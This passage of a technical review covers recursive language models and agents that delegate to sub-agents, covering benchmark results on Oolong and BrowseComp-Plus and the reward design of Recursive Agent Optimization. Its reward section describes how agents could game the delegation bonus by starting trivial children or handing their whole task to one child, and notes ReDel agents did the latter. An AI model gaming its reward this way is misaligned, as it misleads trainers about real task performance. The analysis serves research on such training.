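The third is checking that doesn't end. DeepSeek at depth 2 was asked whether one label was more common than another. It spent 741.5 seconds labelling the questions, counting the labels and comparing the counts in a long essay, but never gave the answer in the required form. According to Wang, the model also kept making new calls in such runs to check answers it already had. Qwen3-Coder similarly classified the same questions five times at depth 1.

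### How far 20 questions go

Each score comes from a single run of 20 questions, so one answer is worth 5 points. From depth 1 to depth 2, DeepSeek's score drops by three answers on retrieval and by the equivalent of less than two on Oolong, while Kimi's Oolong score drops by exactly one. Differences this small could easily be chance. The fall from 100% to 70% is less likely to be chance, since two equally good systems would differ by that much only about one time in fifty, but it compares depth 2 with no RLM rather than with depth 1.

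DeepSeek's 0% on Oolong is also misleading. Wang explains in an appendix that the model found the answers but wrote them as long narratives instead of in the required form. The rise to 42.1% is therefore not evidence that the RLM helped DeepSeek cope with long text, though Wang presents it that way. The bare model was also already writing essays in place of answers, which Wang lists among the failures "unique to the RLM framework".

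There is some doubt about the scoring as well. Wang gives the score for a numerical answer as

max(0, 1 − 0.75·|y − ŷ|)

so a count that is off by one gets 0.25 and a count that is off by two gets nothing. Oolong's own formula gives 0.75 and 0.56. The appendix says that the code matches Oolong's official scoring, so either the formula in the paper is a misprint or the scores aren't comparable with anyone else's.

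Wang took the first 20 questions whose texts were between 1,024 and 65,536 tokens, which is short. Some were probably very short, because the counts in the printed examples are small (one has four abbreviations and three entities). Zhang and colleagues found that an RLM consistently beat GPT-5 only above about 16,000 tokens, so Kimi's fall from 86.6 to 60.0 is not so surprising.

At first, every one of Kimi's RLM runs failed because the software couldn't read answers that came with the model's reasoning attached, so Wang had to write a function to strip the reasoning out. The experiment still shows that an RLM can be extremely slow on a task that the bare model does perfectly in a few seconds.

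### GPT-5 gains from depth and Qwen3-Coder mostly doesn't

Two months after Wang, Zhang and colleagues added their own tests with depth limits of 2 and 3:

| Root model and test | Limit 1 | Limit 2 | Limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Oolong | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, Oolong-Pairs | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, Oolong | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, Oolong-Pairs | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |
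| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |

The 18-point gain for GPT-5 on Oolong-Pairs is the best evidence that depth helps an untrained model, even though it comes from only 20 tasks. The average cost rose only from $0.33 to $0.39 per task. But the test magnifies small improvements, because one wrongly labelled user makes every pair that includes them wrong. If a share *p* of the users is labelled correctly, only about *p*² of the pairs are correct. A rise from 58 to 76 could therefore come from labelling 87% of the users correctly instead of 76%.

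Qwen3-Coder lost 22 points on Oolong when the depth limit went from 1 to 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to syntax errors, which are much more common in Qwen3-Coder's code than in GPT-5's. Once the children also write code, they make the same errors one level down. This explanation is plausible. Zhang and colleagues also state that greater depth made Qwen3-Coder worse on average, but the decline was slight. Its average over the paper's four main tests went from 43.0 to 41.8 and then 41.5, because a gain of more than 20 points on BrowseComp-Plus offset most of the losses on the other tests.

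Raising the limit from 1 to 2 also changes two things at once, a problem that more tasks wouldn't fix. The called model is a bare model at limit 1, but at limit 2 it has a REPL and can call other models. If GPT-5 does better at limit 2, the reason could be that its children can count and check with code, and the grandchildren might contribute nothing. To test this, the children would need a REPL without a function for calling models. Zhang and colleagues don't report that test, and they give only the depth each run was allowed, not the depth it reached. *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* describes separate functions in the current software for a bare call (`llm_query`) and a recursive one (`rlm_query`), so a log of which function each run used would answer part of the question.

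### A coding agent that beat an RLM

The case for giving children more tools got stronger when an ordinary coding agent overtook the RLM. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents are Effective Long-Context Processors*, put long texts into files and gave them to Codex, running on GPT-5, with no special instructions. On 200 questions from Oolong-Synthetic, which draws on ten datasets where Zhang and colleagues used one, the results were:

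| Method | Score | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reading the text itself | 59.22 | $1.421 |
| RLM | 64.38 | $0.920 |
| Codex | 71.75 | $0.194 |

Codex did this mostly without asking a model to judge the items. One question was which user had the most "contradiction" labels among 1,772 pairs of sentences. Codex wrote a program that treated words such as "no", "not" and "never" as signs of a contradiction, looked at the pairs the program flagged, added patterns such as "only one", and ran it again.

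RLMs resorted to this keyword approach when they had no sub-calls, and it seemed to limit their performance on one of the ten datasets. It may work better on some of the others. Many Oolong questions also require only the top-ranked user or label, which a crude rule can identify even if it mislabels many items.

The 7.4-point lead is about one and a half standard errors, assuming the two scores are independent, so it may be partly luck. Codex also beat the RLM on the benchmark's other half, Oolong-Real, by 33.73 to 23.07, although there Codex cost more ($0.42 a question against $0.09 for the RLM).

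### A full agent for every entry

*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026) combines the two approaches. In the Recursive Agent Harness, the parent writes a script, as in an RLM, but each call in the script starts a complete agent. This child agent can read, write and search files, run commands and search the web, and it plans before it starts.

The parent first looks at the document to see how much work there is. It uses structured tool calls for one to five entries, and for more it writes a Python script that creates a task for each entry or group of entries and runs the tasks in parallel. Each child works in its own workspace, can't see its siblings and writes its result to a file. The script combines the results, and the parent reads only what the script prints. Every child can start children of its own, down to a default depth limit of 3.

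With GPT-5 at every level, the Recursive Agent Harness scored 81.36% on 199 questions from Oolong-Synthetic (95% confidence interval 76.0 to 86.5). Lumer and colleagues took the scores for Codex (71.75%) and the RLM (64.38%) from Cao and colleagues. They report a lead of 9.61 points over Codex (interval 4.2 to 14.8) and 16.98 points over the RLM (interval 11.5 to 22.0). With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of GPT-5, the harness scored 89.77%.

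The intervals are too narrow because they treat the two older scores as exact. The questions may also differ. Cao and colleagues drew 200 at random, with an average length of 536,000 tokens, while Lumer and colleagues spread 199 evenly over 13 lengths and report an average of 629,000. Lumer and colleagues also used an extra GPT-5 call to put each of the new harness's replies into the required format. They think this made little difference, since most replies were already in the right form, but Wang's 0% shows how much format can matter on this benchmark.

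Lumer and colleagues credit the improvement to the harness because the model stayed the same. That is reasonable for Codex but less convincing for the RLM, which Cao and colleagues ran in the original paper's exact setting, with GPT-5-mini answering the sub-calls.

Performance also fell with length. The harness with GPT-5 averaged about 93% over the seven lengths up to 64,000 tokens and about 66% over the six lengths from 131,000 tokens up. Lumer and colleagues write that it beat Codex's 71.75% at most lengths, "including 4M tokens", but their figure for GPT-5 at that length is 66.7%. The 71.75% is also Codex's average over all lengths, so without Codex's score at each length, readers can't tell at which lengths the new harness did better.

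They list three sources of lost points. In a few runs, mostly on long texts, the parent answered directly and started no agents. (This contradicts their statement elsewhere that every run produced a spawning script.) Questions with a numerical answer scored 69.33%, against 86% or more for labels, users and comparisons, because Oolong penalizes miscounts steeply. Questions about dates scored 60%, but there were only five of them.

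The paper gives no figures for cost or running time. This is a serious gap because using a full agent to label each sentence is expensive. Assuming each agent uses 5,000 tokens for instructions, planning and tool use, running one for each of 1,772 entries would take about 9 million tokens per question, more than 16 times the length of the text. The parent could reduce this by giving each agent a larger group of entries. Lumer and colleagues say repeated reading of shared text is the main cost and suggest caching, which in earlier work cut the token cost of long agent tasks by up to 80%.

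### Depth, or one wide layer?

These results don't show that the Recursive Agent Harness gained from depth, because Lumer and colleagues didn't vary the depth limit or report how many runs went past the first layer of children. Further layers are of little use on Oolong, since its entries are short and independent and don't need dividing again once the script has handed them out.

The paper's prompts support the same conclusion. The parent's prompt explains how to start sub-agents and includes sample code, while the three prompts for children mention files and shell commands but not sub-agents. The children could have started their own agents, but most of the trees probably had a depth of 1 and a very large fan-out. If so, the gain over Codex probably came from having a model judge entries that Codex judged by keyword. A script that sent each entry to a bare GPT-5 call might do as well for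 far less money, but nobody has published that comparison.

More generally, a program that can loop has less need of depth. If each agent can read *K* tokens and starts *b* children, a tree of depth *d* can cover a text of about

K · b^d

tokens. Take a text of 320,000 tokens and agents that can read 8,000. If every agent splits its part in two, the tree needs six levels below the root, because 2^5 is less than 40 and 2^6 is more. If the root can write a loop, it can start 40 children at once, and one level is enough.

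In *Trained Agentic Context Management*, Sandlund (2026) removed the loop. The agents had two tools, one to read part of a document and one to start a copy of themselves on a subtask, and each could hold only 8,000 tokens. Without training, models used these tools badly. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 delegated only occasionally. They sometimes tried to read the whole document themselves or passed the entire question to a child, like the agents in ReDel that handed on their whole task. Claude Opus 4.6 split documents more sensibly but kept starting more agents. Its huge trees of agents cost more than $300 in a test of 100 questions, and it then counted too many items.

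Training can change this, as it did for Gandhi and colleagues' agents. Sandlund trained a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on examples of good splitting. At 320,000 tokens it scored 47.0% on Oolong's synthetic questions, about the same as GPT-5.4 reading the full text (47.9%), though each score covers only 30 questions. It did worse on tasks where the order of the text mattered and each agent had to read one slice and pass the rest to the next. On one such task, tracking the values of variables, its score fell from 100% at 40,000 tokens to 64% at 320,000. Errors adding up along the chain could explain the decline, but so could the length of the training documents, which were all 14,000 tokens or shorter.

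## Training a model to delegate: Recursive Agent Optimization

Sandlund's model learned to delegate from examples, while Gandhi and colleagues used reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a reward scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. With recursive agents, one attempt is a whole tree of agents, and some of them may have done good work even if the tree failed. The model also made up most of the subtasks itself, so they have no reference answers. Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO) is a way of assigning credit inside such a tree.

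### One model at every node

The root and all its descendants run on the same weights, so one model has to learn both to solve tasks and to set them. Each agent writes Python in a REPL and can call `launch_subagent`. The function is asynchronous, which means that the code can start several children and wait for all of them together. In a crafting game, a parent that needs two ingredients might write:

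```python
reports = await asyncio.gather(
    launch_subagent({"plank": 6}, num_steps=20),
    launch_subagent({"rope": 2}, num_steps=15),
)
```

If the second task depends on the first, the parent can wait for the first report before it writes the second call. The harness limits recursion depth and the number of steps per agent, but a single step can start any number of children, so the size of the tree depends mostly on what the model has learned to do.

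### The reward

Every agent in the tree gets its own reward:

R = s + λ · (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here *s* is the agent's success at its own task, from 0 to 1, and s₁ to sₙ are the successes of the *n* children it started directly. The second term is the delegation bonus, and λ sets its size. If λ = 0.4 and an agent solves its task with two children, one of which succeeds, its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The reward would be 1.4 if both children succeeded and 1 if the agent solved the task alone.

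The method for scoring success depends on the task. In the crafting game, a program can check any subtask exactly. For questions about long documents, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge each child agent's work. Where neither is possible, the root agent's success score can be used for every agent.

Recursive Agent Optimization sets λ to zero for the crafting game because the untrained model already delegated sometimes. With λ at zero, a parent gains from delegating only if delegating helps with its own task. The paper uses 0.4 for the long documents to get delegation started.

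### Why the bonus uses a success rate

The bonus depends on the children's success rate, not on how many succeed. Gandhi and colleagues chose the rate so that the model wouldn't gain by starting extra children just to collect a larger bonus.

If each successful child added 0.4, three trivial subtasks would earn 1.2, more than the agent gets for solving its own task, and ten would earn 4. The reward would have no ceiling, and the easiest way to raise it would be to delegate more subtasks that are sure to succeed. This would be reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. It could happen even if every agent worked correctly and every child's reported success was real.

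Because the bonus depends on the children's success rate, it can't exceed 0.4 however many children the agent starts, so delegation can't make up for failing the task. An agent could still game the bonus by starting children on trivial tasks. If one of its two children succeeds, the bonus is 0.2, and eight more trivial successes would raise it to 0.36. An agent could also pass its whole task to one child and relay the answer, which earns the full 1.4 if the child succeeds. ReDel's agents did much the same without any reward for it. In RAO's web-research tasks, the judge is instructed to fail an agent that delegates its whole task this way, even if its answer is correct.

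A model can also delegate too little if training doesn't encourage it enough. *Kimi K2.5* trained a main agent with a temporary bonus for delegating while its sub-agents stayed fixed. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, a main agent trained this way can stop delegating altogether as the bonus fades.

### Comparing agents that had different tasks

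A reward of 1 means little if every attempt at a task earns 1, so reinforcement learning subtracts a baseline from the reward. The difference, called the advantage, determines whether training makes the agent's actions more or less likely. A common baseline is the average reward of other attempts at the same task. But children in different trees get different tasks, so there are usually no other attempts at a child's task to average.

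Gandhi and colleagues run eight trees for each root task. For every agent in a tree, root or child, the baseline is the average reward of the other seven roots. If λ is zero and four of the eight roots succeed, the baseline in a failed tree is 4/7, or 0.57. The root's advantage is then −0.57, but a child that solved its subtask gets +0.43, so training can reinforce the child's work even though the tree failed.

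The baseline leaves out the tree's own root because its reward depends on the actions under review. The other seven trees ran independently, so for an agent's trajectory τ (everything it did), a baseline *b* changes the expected update by

E[b · ∇log π(τ)] = E[b] · E[∇log π(τ)] = 0

where π(τ) is the probability that the model produces τ. The last factor is always zero, because the probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to one and their total can't change. Subtracting the baseline therefore doesn't bias training. It can leave the updates noisy, since subtasks are often easier than the root task and the baseline doesn't adjust for that.

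Trees also have far more children than roots. A training batch contains 16 root tasks with eight trees each, or 128 roots. If every agent above the bottom level started five children, the next two levels would have 640 and 3,200 agents. The roots would then make up only 3% of the batch, and training would mostly teach the model to be a good leaf. RAO gives each agent at depth *d* the weight

N / ((D + 1) · N_d)

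where *N* is the number of agents in the batch, *N_d* the number at that depth and *D* the greatest depth. In this example, a root gets a weight of 10.3 and an agent on the bottom level 0.41, so each level contributes a third of the total. The rule can overshoot when a level is nearly empty. If only two agents reach the greatest depth, they get as much weight between them as all 128 roots.

Gandhi and colleagues tested the separate rewards and the weighting by training versions with and without them for 100 updates on crafting tasks of medium difficulty. Their project page, *Recursive Agent Optimization (RAO)*, reports that separate rewards did substantially better than the root's reward alone, and that weighting by depth also helped. Without separate rewards, every agent received the root's reward, which punishes good work in a failed tree and rewards bad work in a successful one. *From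 Delegation to Coordination* (2026) addresses the same problem in training a main agent together with one level of sub-agents for web research, where a run that ends in the right answer may still contain misleading reports.

### TextCraft-Synth

The crafting game, TextCraft-Synth, is a harder variant of TextCraft, the game used to test ADaPT. The agent starts with an inventory and has to craft a target item, whose ingredients may themselves need crafting. The recipes are invented and the items have names like "m5_i3", so knowing Minecraft doesn't help. Easy tasks have recipe trees 2 or 3 levels deep, medium ones 4 to 6, and hard ones 7 to 9.

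Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on medium tasks only. One run used a context window of 8,000 tokens in both training and testing. The other used 40,000 tokens in training and 256,000 in testing, which is enough for every task. The single agent was the same model, trained by reinforcement learning without the ability to delegate. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

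| Tasks | Single agent, 8K | Recursive, 8K | Single agent, 256K | Recursive, 256K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 55 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Medium | 17 | 96 | 87 | 98 |
| Hard | 0 | 88 | 20 | 88 |
| All | 24 | 95 | 73 | 96 |

With the large window, the two agents performed similarly on medium tasks but very differently on hard ones. The number of steps may explain this. The single agent could take up to 200 steps in training, but the hard tasks it solved took 252 on average. The recursive agent needed 694 steps for the same tasks, but no agent in the tree took more than about 25, the limit in training. Each agent's share of the job was therefore no longer than what it had handled in training, even though the whole job was longer than anything in training. This fits the finding by Yang and colleagues that models trained with a separate context for each subtask cope better with longer problems.

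The recursive agent was also faster on medium and hard tasks, despite taking more steps. These figures cover only tasks that both agents solved with the large window:

| Tasks | Steps, single | Steps, recursive | Seconds, single | Seconds, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 11 | 21 | 6.6 | 8.8 |
| Medium | 60 | 109 | 38.1 | 20.9 |
| Hard | 252 | 694 | 180.0 | 73.3 |

That makes it 1.8 times as fast on medium tasks and 2.5 times as fast on hard ones. The gain comes from parallel work, since 84% of the calls to sub-agents ran at the same time as others. It also depends on spare hardware, so much of it might disappear on a busy server. Gandhi and colleagues ran one task at a time on eight GPUs, each with its own copy of the model, so sub-agents could use all eight at once while a single agent could use only one at a time.

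Which agent processes fewer tokens depends on whether reread text is counted. On hard tasks, the single agent processed 8.6 million tokens and the recursive one 1.2 million, because a long-running agent rereads its whole history at every step. But software can cache old text and avoid most of the work of rereading it. With perfect caching, the single agent would have processed about 27,000 new tokens and the recursive one about 260,000. If cached text costs a tenth as much as new text, the recursive agent is still cheaper.

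### Does the model choose its depth?

The harness limited trees to a depth of 6 in training and 12 in the test, where they reached a depth of 10. In successful runs, the tree's depth closely followed the recipe's. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the model learned to fit its delegation to the task.

The model had help with this from the game's information function, which reports how many levels of crafting an item needs, and from the instructions, which "highly" recommend delegating intermediate ingredients. An agent that simply delegated every ingredient it had to craft would also produce a tree about as deep as the recipe. In the long-document tests, almost all successful runs stopped at depth 1 although the limit was 2. That was sensible, but the instructions had already told the agent to split the text into chunks and not to use sub-agents on short ones. The results do show that a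 trained model can carry out a deep plan reliably, which the untrained models in Wang's tests at depth 2 couldn't do.

### Oolong-Real

Oolong-Real asks questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games. Gandhi and colleagues trained a model with 30 billion parameters on transcripts of up to about 60,000 tokens, although the training service allowed a context window of only 32,000. They then tested it on 650 questions, with these average scores:

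| Transcript length in tokens | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|
| 55,000 | 0.351 | 0.454 |
| 118,000 | 0.183 | 0.315 |
| 175,000 | 0.129 | 0.249 |
| All | 0.203 | 0.320 |

Between about the 40th and 80th training updates, the root began printing the entire transcript into its own context window, which filled up. It then went back to splitting the text and handing out the pieces. Gandhi and colleagues don't explain the lapse, but a possible cause is that the root and its children share weights. A child given a short chunk should print and read it, and the judge failed children that searched for keywords instead. Training reinforced printing and reading in thousands of children, and the habit could easily have spread to the root.

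On questions where both agents scored above zero, the recursive agent took 175 seconds and the single agent took 13. The recursive agent also used more than 21 times as many tokens. The single agent had learned to search for words and patterns, which is fast but often gives wrong answers.

### Is the single agent a fair comparison?

The recursive agent took about twice as many steps as the single agent in the crafting game and almost nine times as many on Oolong-Real, again on tasks where both had some success. Extra computation alone might explain its lead. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues gave the single agent up to 25 attempts at each task and counted only the best. This favours the single agent, because in practice nobody knows which attempt is best, and a real agent can't always undo its actions.

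With 25 attempts, the single agent solved 48% of the hard crafting tasks, up from 20% but still far below the recursive agent's 88%. Repeated attempts closed about two fifths of that gap, and the rest must have another cause. On Oolong-Real, the single agent scored 0.291 with 197 steps, while the recursive agent scored 0.320 with about 60.

One possible explanation for the recursive agent's advantage is the extra feedback it got in training. In the crafting game, a program checked every subtask the recursive agent set itself, while the single agent got feedback only on whether the whole task had succeeded. This feedback matters, since recursive agents trained with separate rewards did substantially better than those trained on the root agent's reward alone. A fairer comparison would be with a single agent that earned partial credit for every ingredient it crafted, but Gandhi and colleagues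 don't test one.

The single agent's training put it at a disadvantage on Oolong-Real. No transcript fit into its context window during training, so it learned to search for patterns. Its test window of 256,000 tokens was large enough for all three lengths in the table, but it had no practice at reading that much. The result is good evidence that delegation gets around a small training window, but weaker evidence about how recursive agents compare with a single agent trained to read long texts. For reference, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, much larger models from 2025, scored 0.37 on the benchmark.

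The advantage also depends on the task. When Gandhi and colleagues trained agents to answer questions by finding a single email, the recursive agent improved faster at first, but the single agent caught up. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports that sub-agents tend to help when a task divides into parts with few links between them, while a single agent often does better when the parts are closely linked. More agents or deeper recursion didn't reliably help. Crafting suits delegation unusually well because a parent agent can fully describe a subtask by naming an item and a quantity.

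### Checking RAO and changing its reward

In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated RAO training as a baseline for their method, SERA. They used the same small model on TextCraft-Synth, with a maximum depth of 3 and 20 steps per agent, and added a fourth level of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extreme |
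|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, single agent | 79.4 | 13.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Untrained, can delegate | 74.2 | 26.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Trained single agent (better of two) | 94.6 | 32.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAO | 99.1 | 89.1 | 70.3 | 3.4 |
| SERA | 99.1 | 97.8 | 78.9 | 6.1 |

Being able to delegate helped little until the model had trained with it. The trained single agent's scores of zero are less informative, because no agent can craft a hard item in 20 steps if the job takes hundreds. RAO's 70% is more informative because it shows that a tree with three levels below the root can solve most hard recipes, which have 7 to 9 levels, so the ten-level trees were not essential.

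Lyu and colleagues object that RAO rewards an agent for solving subtasks regardless of whether they were the right subtasks to create. In SERA, the parent writes a list of weighted criteria before each child starts, and the same model later scores the child against them. The model is trained separately to write criteria that rank real successes above failures. If the root succeeds, SERA also credits each delegation with its share of the tree's leaves, so a delegation from which four of ten leaves descend earns 0.4.

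SERA beat RAO by 5.4 points on TextCraft-Synth and by 13.1 on a cooking game in which all agents share one kitchen. The credit for leaves accounted for 4.8 points of the gain in the cooking game, where subtasks depend on each other, and none of the gain on TextCraft-Synth. One weakness of this credit is that an agent can get all of it by passing its whole task to one child, because it has then delegated every leaf. Both games are synthetic, and Lyu and colleagues tested only one small model.

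### Training without running the whole tree

Gandhi and colleagues end by noting that reinforcement learning needs many attempts at every task, and running a full tree for each attempt may take too much compute. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, avoided some of this computation by training a root on synthetic tasks, some of which used fake sub-calls that returned prepared answers. The root can still learn how to divide a task and combine the results, because it sees only what the sub-calls return.

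Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on 8,015 example runs of the root and a smaller set of sub-agent runs raised its average score as an RLM over eight long-text benchmarks from 46.1 to 58.5. The trained model made at least one sub-call in 97% of its runs, up from 43%, and needed about a third as many turns. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the tests, because Claude Opus 5.5 designed the synthetic tasks after looking at separate examples from each benchmark.

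Ordinary reinforcement learning on short tasks had less predictable effects. The average number of sub-calls fell from 697 to 417 in an older, weaker model, which came to rely more on plain code, but rose from 87 to 214 in Qwen3.8-27B, which learned to delegate more reliably.

They also tested deeper recursion by chaining four tasks so that each correct answer unlocks the next. The trained model solved 97.5% of these tasks separately, so it should finish about 90% of chains if chaining did no harm. It finished 55.2%, working through all four tasks in one context, and a hint to use recursion lowered this to 47.2%. Further training taught the model to solve one task and pass the rest to a new agent, and its success rate rose to 77.5%, with trees of depth 3. The same recursion training lowered the original Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 19.3% to 9.9%, probably because a fresh context is little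 help to an agent that can't solve its own task.

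## Questions over a fixed set of documents: BrowseComp-Plus

Unlike Oolong's questions, which depend on almost every line of a text, research questions usually depend on very little of what an agent could read. The agent's main task is to find the few relevant documents and combine their information.

One example question in *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. It has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom holds a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. Each clue is weak by itself, since many publications mention cultural traditions and most research authors hold a PhD. Together the clues point to one publication, but confirming it takes three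 web pages, one for the publication and one for each of the two authors described. Someone who has the answer can check it in minutes, but the question contains no obvious phrase to search for.

Searching for the whole question finds few of the documents needed to answer it. Chen and colleagues tried this with BM25, a standard keyword method that ranks documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. On average, the top five results included 1.2% of the documents needed. The best method they tried, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, compares texts by meaning and found 14.5%. An agent therefore has to search in several steps, using what it finds in each to choose the next query.

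### Fixing the documents

BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions from OpenAI's BrowseComp, which tests agents on the live web. Web pages change, search companies don't disclose how they rank results, and benchmark answers leak online, so two agents tested in different months may face different tests. Chen and colleagues replaced the web with a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents.

To build BrowseComp-Plus, researchers gave OpenAI's o3 model each question and its answer and asked for web pages that supported each clue. Student annotators then spent more than 400 hours marking the supporting passages and looking for better pages where o3's fell short. The benchmark kept 830 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions.

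Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, which support its clues. About 2.9 of these are also gold documents, which contain the answer, though not always explicitly. An author's list of publications can be a gold document for a question about how many papers the author wrote, even if the number appears nowhere on the page. The corpus also has about 76 distractors per question. To collect them, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and ran a Google search for each.

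Because the documents are fixed, researchers can vary the agent or the search tool separately and measure the effect of each. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% and 35.4% with the same tools, but 93.5% when it received all the evidence documents, so most of the difficulty is in finding them.

GPT-5 also answered 26.2% of the questions correctly without search, while most of the other models scored below 8%. Chen and colleagues suspect that GPT-5 may have been trained on BrowseComp.

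The document labels help show where an agent went wrong. Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120B each retrieved about half of the evidence documents, but Opus answered 36.1% of the questions correctly and gpt-oss 42.9%, so the difference probably comes from how they used the documents. According to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), no other public benchmark of this kind has such labels for every question.

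### The RLM test

Zhang and colleagues randomly chose 150 of the questions and gave the RLM 1,000 documents for each. These always included the evidence and gold documents, and the rest were chosen at random. The documents for each question totaled 6 to 11 million tokens, at least 22 times what fits in one GPT-5 call. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the average cost per question where the paper gives one.

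| Method | GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Code agent with BM25 search | 51.0 ($0.71) | 12.7 ($0.39) |
| Summarizing agent | 70.5 ($0.57) | 38.0 ($8.98) |
| OpenCode, documents in a file | 94.0 | 58.0 |
| RLM, no sub-calls | 88.0 ($0.44) | 46.0 ($0.82) |
| RLM, depth limit 1 | 91.3 ($0.99) | 44.7 ($0.84) |
| RLM, depth limit 2 | 92.0 ($0.55) | 68.0 ($1.05) |
| RLM, depth limit 3 | 92.0 ($0.51) | 68.7 ($1.10) |

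Claude Code, running on Opus 4.1 with the documents in a file, scored 84.0 at $2.03 a question.

Some of the baselines are weaker than they look. The models alone scored zero because the documents didn't fit in their context windows. GPT-5 would have done better with no documents, judging by the 26.2% it scored that way in Chen and colleagues' test. The code agent scored 51.0% with BM25, less than the 55.9% that GPT-5 reached with BM25 on the full corpus. GPT-5 was set to reason harder in that test, but if the code agent was searching only 1,000 documents, its task was much easier and it should have scored higher. Its low score is probably due to a flaw in that particular agent, so the RLM's 40-point lead is not good evidence against keyword search.

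The summarizing agent reads the documents in order and condenses its notes whenever its context window fills up. In the GPT-5 version, the much cheaper GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries, which is why it cost so much less than the Qwen3-Coder version. (Neither 70.5% nor 51.0% is a possible score on 150 questions marked right or wrong, so a few runs may be missing from those averages.)

### Five questions for $82.50

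With GPT-5, the RLM answered 137 of the 150 questions correctly with sub-calls and 132 without them. Sub-calls added $0.55 per question, or $82.50 in total, which is $16.50 per extra correct answer. The five-answer gap is only about one standard error, so it could disappear in a second run. Qwen3-Coder got two fewer questions right with sub-calls than without.

Most of the RLM's advantage must therefore come from keeping the documents in a variable and searching them with code. The result for OpenCode supports this. OpenCode kept the documents in a file and answered 141 questions, more than any version of the RLM.

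As on CodeQA, the root can search for what it needs and then read it without sub-calls. Six evidence documents of roughly 8,000 tokens each total about 50,000 tokens, which leaves most of GPT-5's context window free.

In a smaller test with 20 questions, Zhang and colleagues increased the number of documents in steps up to 1,000. At 1,000 documents, the RLM answered all 20 questions when it could make sub-calls and 18 when it couldn't. When GPT-5 read the documents directly, it did worse as their number grew, even if BM25 had selected them first.

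### One run, turn by turn

An appendix to the paper traces how GPT-5 handled one question over 1,000 documents totalling 8.3 million tokens. GPT-5 had to name the winner of a beauty pageant held as part of the thirteenth anniversary of a town's yearly festival. According to the question, the festival is named after a vegetable stew made with fish and a salty condiment, and it began between 1995 and 2005, when the authorities changed the theme of an earlier event.

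In the first turn, GPT-5 wrote a function that looks for a keyword in every document and prints the text around each match. Some of its keywords, such as "festival" and "beauty pageant", came from the question. GPT-5 guessed others from memory before it had seen any of the documents, including "dinengdeng" and "pinakbet" (Filipino vegetable dishes), "bagoong" (a fermented fish paste) and Agoo (a town in the province of La Union). The search took less than a fifth of a second.

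In the second turn, GPT-5 picked a promising article from the printed matches and passed it to a sub-call along with the question. The sub-call returned a name, which the code stored in a variable and printed.

In the third turn, GPT-5 used two more sub-calls to check the answer. In the first, it asked for the year, the name of the pageant, the winner's full name and whether this was the thirteenth festival, using the same article. The reply confirmed that it was the thirteenth, in 2017, and gave the same winner with a middle name. The second sub-call removed the middle name, which one line of ordinary code could have done. GPT-5 then returned the correct name.

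The run cost $0.079, about a twelfth of the average. It was also easier than the question suggests, because the article was seventh in the list. The search function stopped after five matches for each keyword, so common words like "festival" probably used up their matches in the first few documents. In a shuffled list, any given document has less than a 1% chance of being in the first seven, so either GPT-5 was lucky or the needed documents tended to come early.

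The question was also meant to require several documents, but GPT-5 answered it from one. To check its answer, GPT-5 sent the same article to the same kind of model, which would catch a misreading but not an error in the article. It didn't check how the festival began in any of the printed steps. Still, it stopped after a brief check, unlike Qwen3-Coder on Oolong-Pairs.

### Deeper trees and other delegating agents

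Raising the depth limit from 1 to 2 gave GPT-5 one more correct answer and cut its average cost per question from $0.99 to $0.55. Zhang and colleagues don't explain the saving, which is too large to be chance. With a limit of 2, GPT-5 answered six more questions correctly than it did without sub-calls, for only $0.11 more per question.

Qwen3-Coder's correct answers rose from 67 to 102, the largest gain from depth in the paper. One possible reason is that a bare sub-call can read about 500,000 characters, or some 15 documents, whereas a child with its own REPL can search hundreds with code. The instructions for deeper runs include an example that gives a child 500 documents. However, the paper prints these instructions as a revision of GPT-5's prompt, which lacks the warning given to Qwen3-Coder that sub-calls are expensive. If Qwen3-Coder ran without that warning at depth 2, the missing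 warning could account for some of the gain.

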